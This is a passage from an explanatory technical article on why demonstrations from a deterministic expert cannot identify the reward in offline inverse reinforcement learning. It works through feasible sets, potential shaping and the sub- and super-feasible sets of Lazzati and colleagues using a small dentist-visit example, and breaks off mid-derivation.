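# Why demonstrations from a deterministic expert cannot identify the reward in offline inverse reinforcement learning

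## What does it mean to recover a reward from recorded behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program is given a numerical reward and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In the inverse problem, we start with recorded behaviour, usually that of a person or machine already good at the task (the "expert"), and look for a reward that would explain it.

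In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem of recovering a reward from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the coefficients of its cost function, and to economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility from choices. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning researchers in a 1998 extended abstract, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. Ng and Russell (2000) then presented three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

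Much of the theory since then lets the learner question the expert further or run new trials in the environment, which is impossible with only old records. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *Offline Inverse RL* that when the records come only from an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation, every reward that is certain to fit them gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Such a reward cannot represent an unpleasant action that someone takes for its consequences, such as going to the dentist.

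### Rewards, policies and a trip to the dentist

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each stage the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state, the action and the stage.

This small made-up example uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. At stage 1, a person either visits the dentist, which leads to health at stage 2, or stays home, which leads to toothache. The person makes no further decisions at stage 2. The rewards are as follows.

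| Action at stage 1 | Reward for the action | State at stage 2 | Reward for the state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | −1 | Healthy | 3 | 2 |
| Stay home | 0 | Toothache | 0 | 0 |

The person always goes because two is more than zero, even though the visit, taken alone, is the worse of the two actions.

A finite-horizon MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a number of stages $H$ (the horizon), a distribution $\mu_0$ over first states, a transition model $p$ and a reward $r$. The transition model gives the probability $p_h(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. The reward $r_h(s,a)$ is a real number. In the dentist example, $H = 2$ and $p_1(\text{healthy} \mid \text{start}, \text{visit}) = 1$. The agent has no choice to make at stage 2, so the reward there depends only on the state.

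A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, usually written $\pi_h(s)$.

The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect from a given state onward:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_t(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big].$$

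The Q-value is the same expectation with the first action fixed in advance. It splits into two parts:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s'),$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\pi} = 0$, since nothing comes after the last stage. The reward $r_h(s,a)$ is what the action brings in itself, and the sum is what it leads to. At the start, the Q-value of a visit is $-1 + 3 = 2$ and that of staying home is $0 + 0 = 0$. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total from the first stage. An optimal agent's choices depend on Q-values, in which present and future reward are already added together, and Cao and colleagues regard pulling the two apart again as the fundamental challenge of the field.

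Many authors, including Cao and colleagues, let the process run forever and multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ satisfies $0 \le \beta < 1$. Discounting keeps the total reward finite, and the other definitions change little.

The support of a policy is the set of states, or of state-action pairs, that an agent following the policy reaches with positive probability. In the example, the support of the person's policy contains the start, the visit and the healthy state, but not toothache or the pair of the start state and the action of staying home.

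### Experts who never vary

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state at the same stage. This is the normal case in theory, since every MDP of the kind above has at least one deterministic optimal policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in both economics and machine learning, adds that a single action generically has the highest Q-value, so a strictly optimal agent has no reason to randomise. Ties occur only when the rewards happen to balance exactly. In the example, with the other rewards unchanged, the person would be indifferent only if the visit were worth exactly −3.

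In real records, people in the same recorded state often choose differently. Economists usually attribute this to circumstances that the person sees but the observer does not. On this view, each person's choices are still deterministic given everything they know, and only look random to the observer. Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the agent is soft-optimal, meaning that it has some chance of taking any action but takes better actions more often.

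"Deterministic" can describe the expert or the environment. Lazzati and colleagues apply it to the expert, whereas Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, applies it to transitions, meaning that each action in each state has one certain outcome. Neither property implies the other. The dentist example has both, but suppose a visit prevented toothache only nine times in ten. The expected total for going would then be $-1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 1.7$, still above 0, so the expert would remain deterministic and always go, even though the environment was random.

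### Why not just copy the expert?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler method if the goal is only to imitate the expert. It fits a policy directly to pairs of states and actions, as an ordinary prediction problem, without assuming that the actions are good. Reward inference, however, assumes that the expert acts optimally or nearly optimally for some reward, and usually also that the expert has correct beliefs about what follows from each action.

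One benefit of the extra assumptions is that the recovered reward can help explain the behaviour. Ng and Russell wanted, among other things, to find out which reward a natural system is optimising, and had human and animal learning in mind. Kang gives the example of a health economist who watches physicians choose treatments and wants to measure how they trade off risk against benefit. A cloned policy would reproduce the prescriptions without quantifying that trade-off. Ng and Russell also thought a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than a policy, which has to list an action for every state.

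The stronger reason to recover the reward is that it lets us predict behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose a new toothpaste protects people who stay home just as well as a visit to the dentist would. Staying home now totals $0 + 3 = 3$ against 2 for the visit, so the person stops going. A forecaster who knew the four rewards and heard about the toothpaste would have predicted this, but a policy cloned from years of appointments would still select the visit.

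Rawat and Rust grant that a model without preferences can predict the response to a new policy if past policies varied enough for the data to show how people respond. As an example where past policy did not vary, they give Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. In 2022 Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences from how people bought and traded cars under the high tax, then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The finding about citizens' welfare requires an estimate of their preferences, because a model of behaviour alone has no measure of who is better off.

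Designers of robots and software often cannot write the reward down. Chess has an obvious one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but nobody has a comparable formula for cleaning a table. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on the model improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is good evidence that the method yields useful routes, but it does not establish whether the fitted preferences are the travellers' own.

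Which reward is recovered matters for forecasting. Cao and colleagues connect this point to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of his own discipline. Lucas argued that people's decision rules are best responses to their circumstances, so the rules change when the circumstances change. Sound predictions about a changed environment may therefore require the agent's actual reward, not just any reward that fits the observed behaviour.

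### What an offline record contains

Offline learning uses a fixed dataset, and the learner cannot put further questions to the expert or run further trials in the environment. According to Lazzati and colleagues, most earlier work on describing all the rewards that fit an expert assumed the online setting, in which the learner decides what to explore and can query the expert anywhere. They consider that far from realistic. An analyst working from a hospital's treatment records or logs of flights by expert pilots, for example, has only the recorded data.

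A dataset from an expert alone is a collection of trajectories,

$$\mathcal{D}^E = \{(s_1^i, a_1^i, s_2^i, a_2^i, \dots, s_H^i)\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

where $i$ numbers the trajectories. It contains:

- the states the expert was in;
- the action the expert chose in each, up to the last stage;
- the state that came next.

It contains no rewards. Kang remarks that this omission is precisely what makes the problem an inverse one.

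In the dentist example, every trajectory is the same: start, visit, healthy. The data lack not only the rewards but also the result of staying home, which is easier to overlook. Staying home is a rejected action, one that was open to the person but that the person never takes, so toothache never appears in the data. An observer may know that people can stay home and still have no record of what happens when they do. Some studies add a second dataset, generated by a "behavioural" policy that also tries other actions, which can provide information missing from the expert's own records.

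### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A record of behaviour may fail to determine the reward because it is too short, or because no record of that kind, however long, could determine it. Econometricians treat these as separate problems, a practice that goes back to Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term "identification" in 1949. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that statistical error may be severe in small samples but diminishes as observations accumulate, whereas gathering more of the same data does not fix a failure of identification.

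Learning the expert's policy is a fairly easy statistical problem. Cao and colleagues give the natural estimator, which divides the number of times the agent took an action in a state by the number of times it was in that state. This ratio converges to the true probability if the state keeps recurring. The same method works for transition probabilities if the state and action keep recurring together. The typical error falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes about four times the data.

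When the expert is deterministic, seeing a state once is enough to learn what the expert does there. The number of expert trajectories that Lazzati and colleagues need to learn the policy therefore depends on the chance of missing part of the expert's path, not on how accurate the final answer has to be. For instance, a state that appears in one trajectory out of ten has a probability of $0.9^{29}$, just under 5 per cent, of remaining unseen after 29 trajectories.

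The question of identification begins where all this work ends. One imagines an observer with unlimited data, who knows the exact probability distribution of the records. Let $P_r$ be the distribution that an expert optimising the reward $r$ generates, leaving ties aside. The reward is identified if different rewards always produce different distributions:

$$P_r = P_{r'} \;\Longrightarrow\; r = r'.$$

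Recorded behaviour usually can't identify the exact reward, so theorists settle for identifying it up to some harmless change. For example, adding the same constant to every reward alters no choice in any environment with a fixed number of stages. But if two rewards that differ in a way that matters produce the same distribution of recorded behaviour, no estimator that uses only the records can distinguish them, as Kang points out.

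The dentist example contains such a pair. The second reward is 1 for a visit and 0 for everything else, which describes someone who enjoys the dentist's chair and does not mind toothache. Going totals 1 and staying home totals 0, so this person also goes every time, and their records are identical to the original person's. More records would not distinguish the two rewards, because a single trajectory is enough to learn the policy without error. But once the toothpaste is on sale, the original person stays home, while the one who enjoys the dentist's chair still goes, because their totals are unchanged.

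Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Cao and colleagues note that Russell had noticed this problem by 1998. Many later methods add a criterion for choosing one of the many rewards that fit. More recent work, including that of Lazzati and colleagues, postpones this choice and describes the feasible set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

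According to Manski, narrowing that set takes either stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. In the dentist example, an observer who assumes that nobody enjoys a visit for its own sake can rule out the rival reward. An observer who would rather not assume this could wait until the toothpaste is available and see whether the person still goes.

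## Which rewards fit a deterministic expert when the environment is fully known?

Even when the observer knows the expert's policy and the full transition model, including what follows from actions the expert never takes, many different rewards make the policy optimal. Researchers knew of this ambiguity long before they studied the offline setting.

### From Kalman to Ng and Russell

Kalman worked on linear-quadratic control, in which the next state of a system depends linearly on its present state and the control, and the cost is quadratic in both. The best control law multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, called the gain. The first step in Kalman's problem, as *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) sets it out, is to determine which gains are optimal for some quadratic cost. If one such cost exists, so do others, because doubling a cost doubles every total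 and does not change the best control. Systems with several state variables leave even more freedom in the choice of cost. With three state variables and one control, for example, the gain has three entries, but a quadratic cost on the state alone has six coefficients.

Cao and colleagues credit Kalman with observing that someone watching the controls learns only that they maximise the Q-value, not that they are the only ones that do. Zhang and Ringh (2023) face the same difficulty in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*. Their estimator converges to the true gain as data accumulate, but the true cost is in general impossible to recover. They left open whether it can be uniquely recovered in some instances of the problem. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) gives sufficient conditions for a unique solution in a different setting, a class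 of continuous-time random systems, including conditions on the form of the cost.

Russell extended the question to Markov decision processes in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed rules of thumb for choosing one reward from it.

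### The condition on Q-values

A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal in every state exactly when

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,\pi_h(s)) \;\ge\; Q_h^{\pi}(s,a) \qquad \text{for every state } s, \text{ stage } h \text{ and action } a.$$

The Q-value on the right is the expected return from taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$. Checking these single departures from the policy is enough to rule out gains from longer ones. At the last stage, the condition requires the expert to take the best action. At the stage before, the expert's later play is therefore already optimal, so the condition compares actions assuming optimal play afterwards. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, back to the first.

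With the policy and the transition model known, each value is a sum of rewards with known weights, so every one of these inequalities is linear in the unknown rewards. Ng and Russell treated the case where the process runs forever and the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their result in a few lines: the reward of the present state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it cancels, and what remains is a comparison of the states that come next. In matrix form,

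$$(P_{\pi} - P_a)(I - \beta P_{\pi})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \qquad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $R$ lists the rewards of the states, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities under the policy and under action $a$, and the inverse matrix converts rewards into values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that an observer can compute all the constraints from the environment and the policy.

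In the dentist example there is one rejected action, so there is one inequality on four unknown numbers:

$$r(\text{home}) + r(\text{toothache}) \;\le\; r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy}).$$

The true reward satisfies the inequality, since $0 + 0 \le -1 + 3$. Its negation, which assigns 1 to the visit and −3 to health, violates it, since 0 is greater than −2. The person's behaviour therefore carries some information about the reward, but not much. Whenever a reward violates the inequality, its negation satisfies it, so even an endless record of appointments rules out only half of the possible rewards.

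### Why a deterministic choice yields only inequalities

A deterministic choice shows which Q-value is the largest, but not by how much. Cao and colleagues point out that an optimal agent's choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. If the reward for the visit fell gradually from −1 to −2.9, the gap between the Q-values of visiting and staying home would shrink from 2 to 0.1, but the person would still go to every appointment. If the reward fell below −3, they would stop going altogether.

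If an optimal expert sometimes went and sometimes stayed home, the two totals would have to be equal, and the observer could replace $\le$ with $=$. A deterministic expert never varies, so the observer gets no such equations.

We can write down every reward that fits. Let $V_h(s)$ be the value of a state under the expert's policy, and let $g_h(s,a)$ be the shortfall of an action, meaning the amount by which its Q-value is below that of the expert's action. Rearranging the definition of the Q-value gives

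$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - g_h(s,a).$$

The shortfall is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for any other. Conversely, if we choose any values, and any shortfalls that obey this rule, the formula gives a reward that makes the policy optimal in every state. The expert's policy therefore restricts the shortfalls but not the values. In the dentist example, the true reward comes from values of 2 at the start, 3 for healthy and 0 for toothache, with a shortfall of 2 for staying home.

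### Some rewards that fit

The formula covers several kinds of reward that the literature discusses separately. The table applies them to the example.

| Reward | Visit | Stay home | Healthy | Toothache | Total for visiting | Total for staying home | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Negated | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | No |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
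| Doubled | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Shaped | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Pays for the expert's action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A constant reward fits because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that such a reward is most likely uninformative about the expert's task. Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better than the others would exclude it, but this gains little, because a reward of 1.001 for the expert's action in each state and 1 for every other action would still fit.

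Multiplying a reward by a positive number scales every difference between totals without changing its sign. This ambiguity is harmless because the scaled reward leads to the same choices as the original in any environment.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that we can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$\beta\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

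to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policies are optimal. The agent gains the potential of each state on arrival and gives it back on departure, so over a whole trajectory everything cancels except the potential of the first state, which no action can affect. With a fixed number of stages and no discounting, $\beta$ is 1 and the potential after the last stage must be zero.

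If the healthy state in the example has a potential of 3 and all other states have a potential of zero, shaping raises the reward for the visit from −1 to 2 and lowers the reward for health from 3 to 0. The totals stay at 2 and 0. Halving the shaped reward gives the earlier rival reward of the person who enjoys the dentist's chair.

Whether shaping is harmless in other environments depends on how we write the reward. As Cao and colleagues note, the 1999 theorem holds for every environment, but it concerns rewards that can depend on the next state. Suppose the toothpaste keeps people healthy at home. If everyone who arrives in the healthy state gets the bonus of 3, staying home earns it too, and the totals are 3 for home and 2 for the visit, just as under the true reward. If we have instead added the bonus to the reward for the visit, as in the table, staying home totals 0 and the forecast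 is wrong. When a reward depends only on the state and action, as in this example, the bonus is always built into the reward for the action in this way.

When the expert rejects more than one action, a reward can fit without being a shaped and rescaled version of the true one, because the expert's behaviour never ranks the rejected actions against each other. The dentist example has only one rejected action, so every reward that makes the visit strictly better is a shaped and rescaled version of the true one. If the person could also try a home remedy, the shortfalls might be 2 for staying home and 1 for the remedy, or the other way round. Shaping leaves shortfalls unchanged and rescaling multiplies them all by the same number, so the two operations cannot turn one of these rewards into the other.

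The reward in the last row of the table is 1 whenever the agent does what the expert does and 0 otherwise. An agent who copies the expert collects the maximum at every stage, so no other policy can do better, whatever the transition model. Cao and colleagues allow any positive reward in place of 1, but the argument requires it to be the same in every state. If copying the expert earned 100 per stage in one state and 1 in another, an agent could do better by giving up a reward of 1 to move to the state with the higher reward. Lazzati and colleagues use 0 for the expert's action and −1 for all others.

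In one sense, this reward lies at the centre of the set of rewards that fit. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) averaged over a bounded part of the set, because the whole set is unbounded and has no average. For a deterministic expert, the rescaled average is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for other actions in the states the expert visits. This follows from the formula above. Lazzati and Metelli let the values range evenly on both sides of zero, so the values average to zero. The shortfalls of rejected actions range from zero to a cap, so they average half the cap, which leaves only a uniform penalty for departing from the expert.

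The answer depends on the bounds. Lazzati and Metelli chose their bounds to give every deterministic policy equal weight. If we instead average over all rewards between −1 and 1 that fit the dentist example, then by symmetry, health gets the same positive reward as the visit, and toothache gets the same negative reward as staying home.

### The corner of a polytope

Geometry gives another way to see how little a deterministic policy reveals. For a policy $\pi$, let $d_h(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at stage $h$. The expected total reward is then a plain weighted sum,

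$$J(\pi; r) = \sum_{h,s,a} d_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a),$$

which we can shorten to $r \cdot d$. The visit frequencies that some policy can achieve form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, because they only have to satisfy linear conditions: none is negative, and the probability of being in a state must match the probability of arriving there.

A person who visits the dentist with probability $q$ has frequencies $(q,\, 1-q,\, q,\, 1-q)$ for visiting, staying home, being healthy and having a toothache. As $q$ goes from 0 to 1, these points trace a line segment whose ends correspond to the two deterministic policies.

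*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a proof that the corners of the polytope are always exactly the deterministic policies. Suppose a deterministic policy's frequencies were the average of two other points. Both points would have to be zero wherever the average is zero, so both would avoid every action the policy avoids, and would come from the same behaviour. In the other direction, every corner is the unique best point for some reward. Since every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, that corner must belong to one. (Deterministic policies that differ only in states they never reach share a corner.)

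The rewards that fit an expert with frequencies $d_E$ are those for which no achievable point scores higher:

$$N(d_E) = \{\, r : r \cdot (d_E - d) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every achievable } d \,\}.$$

Geometers call this set the normal cone at $d_E$. It consists of all directions in which $d_E$ is a furthest point of the polytope. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewards that fit as this cone, restricted to rewards that are non-negative and sum to one so that rescaling no longer matters. This restriction still allows the constant reward, which the paper treats as a degenerate case that needs separate handling.

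The cone of rewards that fit an expert is widest at the corners, where the expert is deterministic. If an expert mixes two policies, their total reward is an average of the two policies' totals, and an average can equal the maximum only if both of its parts do. So every reward that fits the mixture also fits the first policy on its own. The converse is false, because a reward can favour the first policy over the second. In the example, the rewards that fit someone who always goes fill half of a four-dimensional space. Those that fit an optimal person who goes half the time must satisfy an equation, so they form a three-dimensional slice with no volume.

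A theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gives the dimension of the cone of rewards that fit the expert. In the plain discounted problem, with no safety constraints and no bonus for randomness, the cone consists of all potential-shaping terms plus penalties of any size on state-action pairs that the expert never plays. With ten states and four actions, a reward has 40 components. Shaping accounts for 10 dimensions, and a deterministic expert who visits every state leaves 30 pairs unplayed, so the cone has all 40 dimensions. If an optimal expert played every action in every state, only the 10 shaping dimensions would remain, but the reward would be of little interest because every action would be equally good in every state.

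Lazzati and Metelli prove that, in some environments, the rewards that fit one deterministic policy take up more of the cube of rewards between −1 and 1 than the rewards that fit another. How much an observer learns therefore depends partly on which policy the expert follows.

### Two definitions of the feasible set

Metelli and colleagues introduced the feasible set in 2021. Their definition imposes the inequality on Q-values in every state and at every stage. Lazzati and colleagues replaced it in 2024 with a weaker requirement:

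$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : J(\pi^E; r) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi; r) \,\},$$

where $\pi^E$ is the expert's policy and $J$ measures the expected total from the starting states. The expert must do as well as possible from where it actually begins. What it would do in states it never reaches no longer matters.

The two definitions agree in the dentist example, because toothache involves no decision. Suppose, though, that someone with toothache could either take a painkiller or put up with the pain, and that this person would take the painkiller. The 2021 definition then requires two things:

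- staying home and taking the painkiller must not total more than visiting and being healthy;
- taking the painkiller must be worth at least as much as putting up with the pain.

The second requirement, which concerns a decision this person never faces, does not apply under the 2024 definition. The observer instead has to check that staying home is no better than the visit, however the person would treat the toothache. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Their set requires the inequalities only in states the expert visits, but for every policy that agrees with the expert in those states. Their set contains the 2021 set, and the two are equal when the expert visits every state at every stage.

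The revision matters offline because the observer cannot ask the expert what it would do in an unvisited state. Learning the older set would require records covering every state at every stage. Learning the newer set requires the expert's policy only in the states the expert visits, and the newer set is almost as useful for training an agent. An agent trained on one of the additional rewards can match the expert's total reward by acting as the expert does in those states, and it never enters the states where the two would differ.

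Both definitions classify a reward as either fitting or not fitting. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) argue for a graded measure based on how far the expert's total falls below the best possible total. This shortfall is 2 under the negated dentist reward but only 0.01 under a reward that makes the visit slightly worse than the alternative, though the feasible set excludes both rewards. The graded measure works better with large state spaces and imperfect experts, but it does not reduce the ambiguity, because a constant reward has a shortfall of zero, just as the true reward does.

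Under the 2024 definition, testing whether a reward belongs to the feasible set still generally requires the observer to know where the rejected actions lead. In the dentist example, we could include $r(\text{toothache})$ in the inequality only because we were told that staying home causes toothache.

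## What is lost when the data show only the expert's own choices?

So far the observer has known that staying home leads to toothache. The person's appointment records alone do not show this, because the person never stays home.

This problem is separate from the ambiguity in the previous section, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes for a fixed transition model. In the offline problem, we can also hold the reward and the expert's policy fixed and vary the environment. This may change whether the reward fits without changing the records.

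### Two environments with the same records

Suppose the observer knows that a person can be healthy or in pain at stage 2, but doesn't know whether staying home leads to toothache or leaves the person healthy. Someone who always goes to the dentist produces the same records in both cases: start, visit, healthy.

| Staying home leads to | A reward fits if | Does the true reward fit? |
|---|---|---|
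| Toothache | $r(\text{home}) + r(\text{toothache}) \le r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy})$ | Yes, since 0 ≤ 2 |
| Health | $r(\text{home}) + r(\text{healthy}) \le r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy})$ | No, since 3 > 2 |

If staying home were harmless, a person with the true reward would stay home, so they would not have produced these records. But the observer does not know the true reward, and someone with a different reward could still have produced them. The observer cannot tell whether the true reward fits the records without knowing which environment the person lives in.

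Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set when the data leave out part of the environment, even if the algorithm is given the expert's policy in advance and has only the environment left to learn. Here, learning a quantity means estimating it to any desired accuracy, with any desired probability short of certainty, from a finite number of samples.

The proof by contradiction uses two environments that differ only in the effect of an action that never appears in the data. If $c$ is the distance between their feasible sets, no estimate can be closer than $c/2$ to both. (Lazzati and colleagues use a measure of distance that obeys only a relaxed triangle inequality, so they need a smaller radius, but the argument is the same.) A successful algorithm would have to produce an estimate closer than $c/2$ to the correct set more than half the time in each environment.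 Since the data have the same distribution in both environments, the algorithm's output does too. The estimate would then be close to each set with probability above one half, which is impossible because it can't be close to both at once.

The exact conditions depend on which definition of the feasible set we use:

- Under the 2021 definition, which covers every state, the set is not learnable if the data miss even one combination of state, action and stage.
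- Under the 2024 definition, which considers only the expert's total from the start, the theorem adds a second condition. Some policy must be able to reach at least one of the states that the data miss.

In both cases, the gap has to come before the last stage, because the effects of the final action cannot change any total.

The second condition excludes gaps in the data that do not matter. Suppose the data cover everything except a stage 1 state in which nobody starts. The expert's total does not depend on that state, so the 2024 set remains learnable, although the 2021 set does not. The condition is sufficient for unlearnability but not necessary. If staying home were in fact harmless, the records would contain every state anyone could reach. But the observer still could not rule out that staying home causes toothache, so the feasible set would be unlearnable.

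Records from a deterministic expert always have gaps of this kind. In the earlier problem with ten states and four actions, more trajectories improve the estimates for the ten state-action pairs the expert visits but provide no information about the other 30.

The graded measure from the previous section, how far the expert's total falls short of the best total, cannot be learned either. Lazzati and colleagues prove this in *Reward Compatibility* using an example with the same structure as the dentist example. Under the true dentist reward, the shortfall is 0 if staying home is harmful. If staying home is harmless, the best total is 3 and the person gets only 2, so the shortfall is 1.

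### Rewards that certainly fit and rewards that possibly fit

If the observer cannot learn the feasible set itself, the next best thing is to bound it from both sides. Let $\mathcal{R}_{p}$ be the set of rewards that fit when the transition model is $p$, and let $[p]$ be the collection of all transition models that agree with the true one wherever the data show what happens. Lazzati and colleagues define

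$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} = \bigcap_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}, \qquad \mathcal{R}^{\cup} = \bigcup_{p' \in [p]} \mathcal{R}_{p'}.$$

The sub-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cap}$ contains the rewards that fit in every environment the data allow, so they are certain to fit. The super-feasible set $\mathcal{R}^{\cup}$ contains the rewards that fit in at least one such environment, so they remain possible. The true transition model is one of those in $[p]$, which gives

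$$\mathcal{R}^{\cap} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{p} \subseteq \mathcal{R}^{\cup}.$$

If the data show the effects of every action in every state, $[p]$ contains only the true model and all three sets coincide.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that these are the tightest bounds anyone can learn from the data. A guess could match the feasible set exactly by luck, but their result concerns rules that always produce the same set of rewards from the same data. Suppose a rule adds a reward to the sub-feasible set. That reward fails to fit in at least one environment the data allow. If the expert were acting in that environment, the data would look the same, so the rule would still add the reward and would be wrong. Similarly, a rule that removes a reward from the super-feasible set is wrong in any allowed environment where that reward fits.

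The original paper's notation changes between the displayed definition of $[p]$ and the explicit formulas just below it. The definition uses the models that agree wherever the expert goes, while the formulas use the models that agree wherever the behavioural policy goes. The behavioural policy is the one that collected the data on the environment. When it tries more actions than the expert, its data rule out more models, so the formulas give tighter bounds, which are the ones the theorem describes. When all the data come from the expert, the two policies are the same, so the definition and the formulas use the same models.

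*Reward Compatibility* describes the same sets through shortfalls. A reward is certain to fit if its shortfall is zero in the worst environment the data allow, and possible if its shortfall is zero in the best one. (The chain of inclusions printed in that paper has its two ends swapped.)

### The "bitter lesson"

Neither set is ever empty. A constant reward is certain to fit, and so is a reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for every other. The question is whether the sub-feasible set contains anything more informative. Lazzati and colleagues answer it in a section titled "A Bitter Lesson". Their Proposition 8.1 applies when there are at least two actions and the only data are records of a deterministic expert. For every reward in the sub-feasible set,

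$$r_h(s, \pi^E_h(s)) \;\ge\; r_h(s,a) \qquad \text{for every visited state } s \text{ and stage } h, \text{ and every action } a.$$

A reward is certain to fit the demonstrations only if, in every state the expert visits, the expert's action brings at least as much immediate reward as any other action.

The proof has four steps. Let $r$ be a reward that is certain to fit, and let $s$ be a state that the expert visits at stage $h$. Let $a^E$ be the expert's action there and $a$ an action the expert did not choose. Let $V^*_{h+1}(s')$ be the value of state $s'$ under the best possible play from stage $h+1$ onward.

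1. Since $r$ fits in every allowed environment, the expert's action must be optimal in each of them:

$$r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p'_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*_{h+1}(s') \;\le\; r_h(s,a^E) + \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s').$$

2. The records show where $a^E$ leads, so the probabilities on the right are the true ones. They do not show where $a$ leads, so the inequality has to hold for every choice of the probabilities $p'_h(\cdot \mid s,a)$ on the left.

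3. One possibility is that $a$ always leads to the best next state. Choosing this possibility does not affect the values $V^*_{h+1}$, which depend only on what happens from stage $h+1$ onward. The inequality becomes

$$r_h(s,a) \;\le\; r_h(s,a^E) - \Big[\max_{s'} V^*_{h+1}(s') - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a^E)\,V^*_{h+1}(s')\Big].$$

4. The bracket subtracts an average of values from the largest value, so it cannot be negative. Hence $r_h(s,a) \le r_h(s,a^E)$.

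A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion. The observer cannot rule out that the rejected action leads exactly where the expert's action leads, in which case the two sums in step 1 are equal and cancel. The longer argument gives a stronger inequality because it also establishes how much better the expert's action has to be.

The bracket is positive whenever the expert might end up somewhere other than the best next state. Suppose again that a visit prevents toothache only nine times in ten. If health is worth 3 and toothache 0, the best next state is worth 3 and the expert's average is 2.7. A reward with these values is now certain to fit only if the visit brings at least 0.3 more than staying home. The records include toothache, because one visit in ten ends in it, but they still do not show whether staying home leads to it, so randomness in the environment cannot replace variation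 in the expert's choices.

The proposition's condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose someone gets a reward of 1 from the visit, 0 from staying home, 0 from health and 5 from toothache. The visit is the more pleasant action, but if staying home leads to toothache, this person would rather stay home. This reward may therefore not fit the data, even though it satisfies the condition.

At the last stage, the true reward satisfies the proposition's inequality, because no consequences follow and an optimal expert takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Before the last stage, the inequality excludes every reward function under which the expert accepts a lower immediate reward to gain more later.

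### What the appointment records can establish

To work out both sets for the dentist example, let $u$ be the unknown probability that someone who stays home is healthy at stage 2. A reward fits if

$$r(\text{home}) + u\,r(\text{healthy}) + (1-u)\,r(\text{toothache}) \;\le\; r(\text{visit}) + r(\text{healthy}).$$

The left side changes linearly with $u$, so it is largest and smallest when $u$ is 0 or 1. We therefore need to check only those two cases. A reward is certain to fit if

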